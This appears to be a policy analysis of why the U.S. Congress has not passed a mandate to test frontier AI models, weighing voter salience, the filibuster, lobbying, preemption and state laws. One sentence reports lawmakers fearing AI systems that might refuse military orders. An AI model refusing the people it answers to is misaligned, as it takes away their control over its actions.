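Any bill that has not become law when the 119th Congress ends in early January will expire, including S. 2938 and the July FRONTIER Act. A sponsor who still wants the bill passed will have to reintroduce it. Committees will then start over, although they can reuse the text and what they learned from earlier hearings.

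#### Plans for the new Congress

The change in Senate control puts Cantwell in line to chair the Commerce Committee, where S. 2938 has been pending since 2025. Her framework could become more than one bill. Her committee staff said they wanted any legislation to be bipartisan.

Other members want new bodies to deal with AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has proposed a joint committee of both chambers, modeled on the one Congress set up in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology. Beyer, Moran and the California Democrat George Whitesides are launching a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). A caucus is an informal group that can't hold a binding vote on a bill, but it could help members agree on a text. Lieu's select committee would have more standing, and House Democrats could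 create it in January without the approval of the Senate or the president.

Rep. Whitesides's office is also promoting a narrower bill that he co-leads, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. It would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can research and develop new AI models by themselves. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Tracking these abilities would probably involve some testing, but that differs from requiring each developer to submit its models.

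Members disagree about how much Congress will do. Sanders, who wants it to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, told CNN that people in the Senate were "beginning to wake up." Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican from Kentucky, wrote, "I don’t think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," and argued that technology companies fund politicians and write their own rules.

For now the voluntary system is moving faster than the legislation. On December 3 the White House published the first deadlines under the September accord, after a meeting between the six companies and a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By December 31 each company is to hire an auditor, form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a timetable for technical controls. Stan reports that minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January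 31, 2027, and that the companies aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same date. The new Congress will have been in office for about four weeks by then.

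## Does low salience explain why Congress has not acted?

Low salience is part of the reason Congress has not passed an AI testing mandate. Few voters judge candidates on the issue, so party leaders can ignore it and a president can oppose a mandate without much risk at the next election, while companies can hold out for better terms. But Congress sometimes passes laws that hardly any voters are thinking about, and has rejected popular bills that many voters cared about. Low salience probably mattered mainly because it left several other obstacles in place.

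### How voters' attention changes policy

The rules on corporate takeovers matter a great deal to companies and very little to most voters. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied those rules in Europe and Japan and concluded in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010) that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." When voters aren't watching, which he calls quiet politics, companies get much of what they want through lobbying, informal deals and expertise that officials lack. Politicians who side with companies on an issue that voters are following may lose support.

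AI testing seems well suited to quiet politics, since the companies know far more about their models than anyone in Congress does. But the companies disagree with each other, and Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, notes that on obscure issues nobody is likely to challenge the experts' bias toward business unless businesses are divided. He also describes how British banks stopped defending their common interests after the financial crisis and each fought for itself, once it was clear that the government would impose harsh reforms. A government determined to require AI testing might be able to divide the AI companies in the same way.

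Evidence from issues that voters often notice also supports the theory. In a study of business lobbying described in the journal American Affairs, Mark A. Smith looked at more than 2,000 issues on which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce took a position and found that the Chamber tended to lose unless the public was on its side. The journal's explanation is that the issues on which American businesses can unite are often ones that voters notice.

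The best-known evidence on salience comes from the states. In 2012 Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared public opinion with state policy on a range of issues and found that policy matched the majority's view only about half the time, but more often on salient issues. A later article, *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, found some improvement on seven health and immigration policies, and that states were more likely to move toward the majority when it was large. A very large majority supports AI testing. But voters already care about health and immigration, so the finding may not apply to a subject they rarely think about.

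Individual legislators seem to match majority opinion somewhat more often than policy as a whole does. Matsusaka (2025) found that they voted with majority opinion 66% of the time. But a study like this can only count votes that took place, and the main problem for AI testing is that Congress hasn't voted on it.

The evidence on salience is mixed. A student thesis by Persano compared public opinion with state policies enacted between 2018 and 2022. Policies on abortion and gun control, which are highly salient, responded most to public support, but several technical policies that Persano classed as low in salience matched majority opinion more often. One of these was Medicaid expansion, which may not have been very obscure, since several states put it on the ballot. Salient issues also differ from obscure ones in other ways, such as how many groups organize around them, and comparing issues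 can't fully separate the effects of these differences from the effect of salience.

### What congressional staff believe

In Culpepper's account, voters influence a government only when the government thinks they are paying attention. The beliefs that members of Congress and their staff hold about voters may therefore matter more than voters' answers to a poll.

Punchbowl News and the public affairs firm LSG surveyed senior congressional staff from April 6 to 24, 2026, according to Punchbowl News' *Democratic Hill aides*. Only 6% put AI or data centers among the three issues that would matter most to voters in the midterms, compared with 93% for inflation, 74% for the economy and 37% for healthcare. Democratic and Republican staff hardly differed on AI, at 7% and 5%. The survey is small. An earlier edition, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025), had 85 respondents,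 and 6% of 85 is about five people.

The staff were roughly right about AI. When polls made voters choose one issue, 1% to 3% chose AI, so staff who had read those polls had no reason to tell their bosses to worry. The staff may have been wrong about data centers, which more than half of voters called a major factor in November. But that question asked voters to rate the issue, not to choose it over others, and the staff had given their answers seven months earlier.

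Staff also doubted that Congress would act. In the same survey, Punchbowl News reported, 11% thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass by the end of the Congress, compared with 37% for a bill on cryptocurrency markets. Cryptocurrency is not a leading concern of voters either, so staff evidently expected a bill's prospects to depend on more than voters' attention. The crypto industry wanted a law and had spent heavily to get one. In an older, undated edition of the survey, 13% thought Congress was likely to pass AI regulation that year, so staff expectations had barely changed.

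One news report fits the salience explanation well. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. Those costs were voters' most common complaint about AI data centers, and no similar last-minute measure on model testing had a chance.

Not all of lawmakers' worries about AI come from voters, though. At a House roundtable in April, members from both parties described their own fears, from leaks of government data to systems that might refuse military orders, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that a resigning Anthropic researcher's warnings jolted some lawmakers in September. Her sources thought only the bill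 that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were writing had a chance of passing before 2027.

That momentum lasted less than three weeks. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill by September 29, and that Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame duck session. Fear among lawmakers had started serious negotiations without any pressure from voters, but it was not enough to finish them.

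### The other explanations

#### The 60-vote threshold

Most bills need 60 of 100 senators to end debate, so a minority can block them. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass K Street* (2026) found in March 2026 that 93% of 187 lobbyists and other Washington policy professionals thought Senate Republicans were unlikely to abolish this rule that year.

The House needs only a simple majority to pass a bill, but it never voted on an AI testing bill, which suggests that the Senate's 60-vote threshold was not the main obstacle. The threshold could still have had an indirect effect, because House leaders may see little point in a difficult vote on a bill that will fail in the Senate. The threshold does matter for other technology bills. The crypto bill had a powerful industry behind it and had reached the Senate floor, yet Akin Gump's *Legislative Outlook* (2026) judged that it probably lacked 60 votes.

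#### Leaders' control of the floor

Party leaders decide which bills get a vote. If they are what stopped AI testing, bills should clear committee and go no further, as eleven AI bills did in the summer of 2026. But Boudreaux (2026) reports in *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* that none of the broader proposals for a federal AI framework had left committee in either chamber by August. Leaders of both parties had responded coolly to a bipartisan proposal from June and indicated that they wanted something more robust.

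A few senators can also keep a bill out of the large packages that Congress has to pass. In 2024 supporters tried to attach several AI bills to such a package, including one to write the government's AI Safety Institute into law. The bills had support from both parties and from industry. Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) reports that a few Republican holdouts stopped them, including Cruz, who considered the bills an extension of the Biden administration's approach.

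Congress also had little time to act. Duball (2026) calculated in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* that, as of July 21, the House and Senate had only 33 working days in common left in the year. In the spring, Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) listed the war with Iran and government funding among the subjects competing with AI. But a crowded schedule is partly a result of salience, because leaders make time for issues they think voters will punish them for neglecting.

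Leaders can also lose control of the floor. A majority of House members can force a vote by signing a discharge petition, and in November 2025 they did so for a bill to release the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Speaker Johnson had resisted the vote, and Trump had long opposed it. The bill passed the House 427–1, and Trump signed it the next day. Few issues had received more attention that year, and members would have struggled to justify opposing the bill. An AI testing bill would be harder to pass because, unlike releasing the files, it would impose costs on an industry. Still, the case is good evidence that public anger can overcome resistance from both a speaker and a president.

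#### The president

If Trump's opposition explains why Congress has not acted, we would expect Republicans to avoid testing bills and Congress to have made more progress under a friendlier president. The first expectation fits the record fairly well, since few Republicans in Congress have backed a mandate, even though 90% of Trump's voters supported the White House's testing plan in May.

Presidential opposition doesn't fit as an explanation for Congress's inaction. In 2023 President Biden used an executive order to make developers of the largest models report their safety test results, and Congress did not write that requirement into law. Republicans controlled the House at the time, so this is weak evidence about whether a supportive president could get a law passed. Still, Congress had been inactive for years before Trump called the danger a hoax. Before that, in March 2026, he had asked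 Congress for a federal AI framework, so the White House was pressing for some kind of law for several months.

#### Preemption

If disagreement over state laws is what keeps Congress from acting, bills that override those laws should lose support from Democrats and safety groups, and bills that leave them in place should lose support from Republicans. The history of the FRONTIER Act closely matches this prediction. Some Democrats disliked the version with preemption, and the Republican co-author has not formally signed on to the version without it.

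The dispute is partly within the parties. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican who favors some preemption, said that even people who share her view can't agree on how much, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* reported a survey of congressional aides in which 57% wanted a mix of federal and state rules and 37% wanted only federal rules, with almost no difference between the parties. If members share their aides' views, a compromise should be possible.

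Preemption is a poor explanation for why the Hawley–Blumenthal bill has been in committee since September 2025, because the bill was never meant to override state laws. Congress could also require testing without preemption. Members link the two because companies want protection from state laws in return for accepting federal ones. Companies can ask for that protection more easily when voters aren't already demanding a federal law.

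#### Industry lobbying

AI companies have lost some important fights in Congress, so the lobbying explanation cannot simply be that Congress does what they want. In 2024 Congress did not pass bills they supported. Much of the industry also wanted a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in 2025.

Voters' attention can't explain that vote very well, because AI had low salience in July 2025 too. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that advocacy groups gave senators other reasons to object. Cruz had tied the moratorium to broadband grants to satisfy the Senate's budget rules, and the groups warned that states with AI laws might lose their share of a $42 billion program, not just of $500 million in new money. Blackburn agreed to a weaker, five-year version but withdrew after the groups told her that a loophole would undo Tennessee's protections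 for children and artists. Supporters of testing could try the same approach, although a warning about lost broadband money is much more concrete than anything they can say about a model's hacking skills.

A more modest version of the explanation, that companies can delay a bill, has better support. The Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar bill was nearly ready when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's summary of a Punchbowl News report. Anthropic wanted the bill to require companies to disclose their systems' risks to the public, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power of injunction. A single company that favors regulation seems to have held up the most promising bill in the Senate. A single drug company probably could not do the same to a bill on drug prices, which millions of voters follow.

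#### China

Fear of falling behind China doesn't determine a member's position on AI testing. Speaker Johnson cited it in September as a reason to oppose measures that might slow American companies. But Hawley, one of the Senate's harshest critics of China, wants mandatory testing, and in January 2025 he introduced a bill to cut American ties with Chinese AI. Some members may cite China because it is a respectable reason for an objection they hold on other grounds.

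The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, notes that China has also passed targeted AI laws and is working on broader ones. It adds that some analysts think the European Union's AI Act creates barriers for companies, so a member of Congress could reasonably worry about a broad American law while accepting a narrow one on testing.

#### Doubts about who should test what

Members of Congress might agree that someone should test AI models and still be unsure who can do it. The five proposals for a testing mandate differ on whether to give the job to the Energy Department, the Commerce Department, independent organizations or some mix, and Senate negotiators hadn't settled the question in September.

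Congress also has few people who could judge the options. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, sees this as part of an old problem of how to professionalize a legislature of amateurs. The article also notes that the chipmaker Nvidia has many chip experts but also a commercial interest in the rules on chip sales. Likewise, many of the people who know most about testing frontier models work for the companies that a law would cover.

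These doubts are sincere and reasonable. But Congress passed neither the 2024 bill on the AI Safety Institute nor the 2026 bill on voluntary testing standards, two smaller measures that would help to resolve them. Both should have been easy to pass if these doubts were the main obstacle.

#### How the obstacles add up

Suppose a testing bill has to get past a committee, the House leadership, the Senate leadership, 60 senators and the president, with a 60% chance at each point. If the chances are independent, the bill becomes law about 8% of the time. Abolishing the 60-vote threshold, if that removed one of the five points entirely, would raise this only to about 13%. But if voters cared enough to raise the chance at every point to 80%, the bill would become law about 33% of the time.

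The numbers are invented, and the chances wouldn't be independent, since a speaker is more likely to schedule a bill that the president supports. But the example shows why it can be misleading to single out low salience or any other obstacle as the cause. A bill can fail even if no single obstacle is very large, and public pressure is one of the few things that can reduce all of them at once.

Congress can act without public pressure when nobody powerful objects. In June 2024, Cruz and Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It became law in May 2025 with only two votes against it in the House. Few voters would have named the subject as the country's most important problem, but the president and large technology companies supported the bill, and nobody wanted to defend the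 practice. In 2026, the same two senators negotiated over a frontier AI bill but failed to produce one. There was about as little pressure from voters, but the people involved disagreed much more.

### Background checks for gun buyers

The history of background checks for gun buyers is the strongest reason not to expect too much from salience. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Polls in the following months found that more than eight in ten Americans wanted background checks for private sales and sales at gun shows. In April 2013 a bill to expand the checks won a 54–46 majority in the Senate but needed 60 votes to advance.

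Voter attention got gun background checks a floor vote, which AI testing hasn't had, but the Senate's 60-vote threshold then stopped them. The House passed similar bills in 2019 and 2021, but the Senate never voted on either. AI testing could still fail even if it became as salient as guns were after the Parkland shooting. Guns were then about four times as salient as technology and AI together were in Pew's July 2026 poll.

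Support for background checks was also weaker than the polls suggested. The week after the Senate vote, a poll of about 1,000 adults by the *Washington Post* and Pew found that 47% were angry or disappointed about the result, while 39% were happy or relieved. Many people who had supported the checks in principle apparently didn't mind when a real bill failed, perhaps because the vote had become part of the parties' larger fight over guns. Support for AI testing could prove similarly weak if testing became a partisan issue.

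More attention from voters would probably help AI testing more than it helped background checks for gun buyers. Opponents of gun control include millions of gun owners who follow the subject closely and vote on it, especially in Republican primaries. There is no sign of a comparable group that would vote against a senator for requiring tests of AI models. Opponents of AI testing have money, but AI super PACs rarely used it to argue against regulation, presumably because they didn't expect voters to agree.

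Congress eventually passed a narrower gun law in June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. It extended background checks on buyers under 21, and 15 Republican senators voted for it. Public attention put members under pressure to act quickly, but they still needed terms that at least ten Republican senators could accept.

### What the states did

California's SB 1047 would have been the country's first real testing mandate. It would have made developers of the most expensive models assess before release whether a model could cause catastrophic harm, take precautions against that harm, and hire an outside auditor every year. The legislature passed it by wide margins in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

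David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) asked 800 likely voters in May about requiring companies to test their most powerful AI systems for safety risks before release. Of those surveyed, 77% supported the proposal and 55% supported it strongly. Support rose to 82% after people heard more about it, though the firm's summary describes only arguments in the bill's favor and doesn't name a sponsor. The survey also found that 61% called AI safety rules a very important priority for the state, but such a rating is weak evidence of whether anyone would vote against Newsom over a veto.

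Several explanations fit the veto. OpenAI, Google, Meta and some of California's Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. Newsom said he vetoed it because it regulated models according to their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings. Low salience also meant he had little to fear from voters if he was wrong. But low salience had not kept the legislature from passing a stronger bill than anything Congress has voted on, over the objections of some of the state's largest companies.

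Three states have since passed AI safety laws, although AI ranked low among voters' concerns throughout. The table compares them with SB 1047.

| Measure | Outcome | Required tests before release | Required outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes, by the developer | Every year |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No set tests; developers publish their own safety frameworks | No |
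| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | No set tests; developers publish their own safety frameworks | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027 | No set tests; developers publish their own safety frameworks | Every year from 2028 |

None of the three new laws requires testing in the way the bills by Hawley, Schiff or Trahan would. California protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report serious safety incidents, while New York gives them 72 hours and can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law comes closest to a testing mandate. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. But an annual audit could come many months after a model's release.

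This pattern fits Culpepper's theory better than it fits the simpler claim that nothing happens when voters aren't interested. Quiet politics gives companies more say over what a law contains, and the laws that passed were milder than the one Newsom vetoed. Anthropic publicly backed SB 53 before he signed it.

The states also had fewer obstacles. Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office in all three, none of the legislatures needs a 60% vote to end debate, and state bills don't need Trump's signature. With the same invented 60% chance at each step, a bill that needs the approval of only two chambers and a governor would become law about 22% of the time, compared with 8% for a bill in Congress. Voters in California, New York and Illinois may also care somewhat more about AI than voters elsewhere, but no poll suggests that the difference is large enough to explain why those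 states passed laws and Congress has not.

### Is it too early to expect a law?

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill less than three years later. Congress has often taken much longer to regulate a new technology. It passed the first major federal car safety law in 1966, more than half a century after Americans began driving mass-produced cars. Most bills also never pass, and only about 2% of those introduced in recent Congresses became law under their own number. At that rate, five independent testing bills would have about a 10% chance of producing at least one law. Three of the five current proposals are only weeks old.

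Delay is normal in Congress, which is a good reason not to treat the lack of a law as proof that voters don't care. But Congress can move faster. It created a commission to control nuclear technology in 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, and it passed the Take It Down Act within a year of its introduction. Knowing how common delay is also doesn't explain what causes it.

The history of drug testing suggests that low salience may often be why Congress does not act. In 1933 the Roosevelt administration backed a bill to replace the country's weak drug law, but the bill stalled in Congress for more than four years while manufacturers fought over its terms. In the fall of 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine without checking whether it was poisonous, and the medicine killed more than 100 people, many of them children. By June 1938 Congress had passed a law that required companies to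 show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Five years was a normal delay for a major law, but without the deaths the delay might have been much longer, and the law might not have required safety tests.

The next two years should help show which explanation is right. If Congress has simply needed time, it could pass a testing mandate in 2027 or 2028 even with AI still at 2% or 3% on voters' lists. If low salience is the main problem, the new bills will probably stall as the old ones did, unless a serious accident changes what voters care about. The outcome may be hard to interpret, because Democrats will control both chambers but a Republican president can veto whatever they pass.
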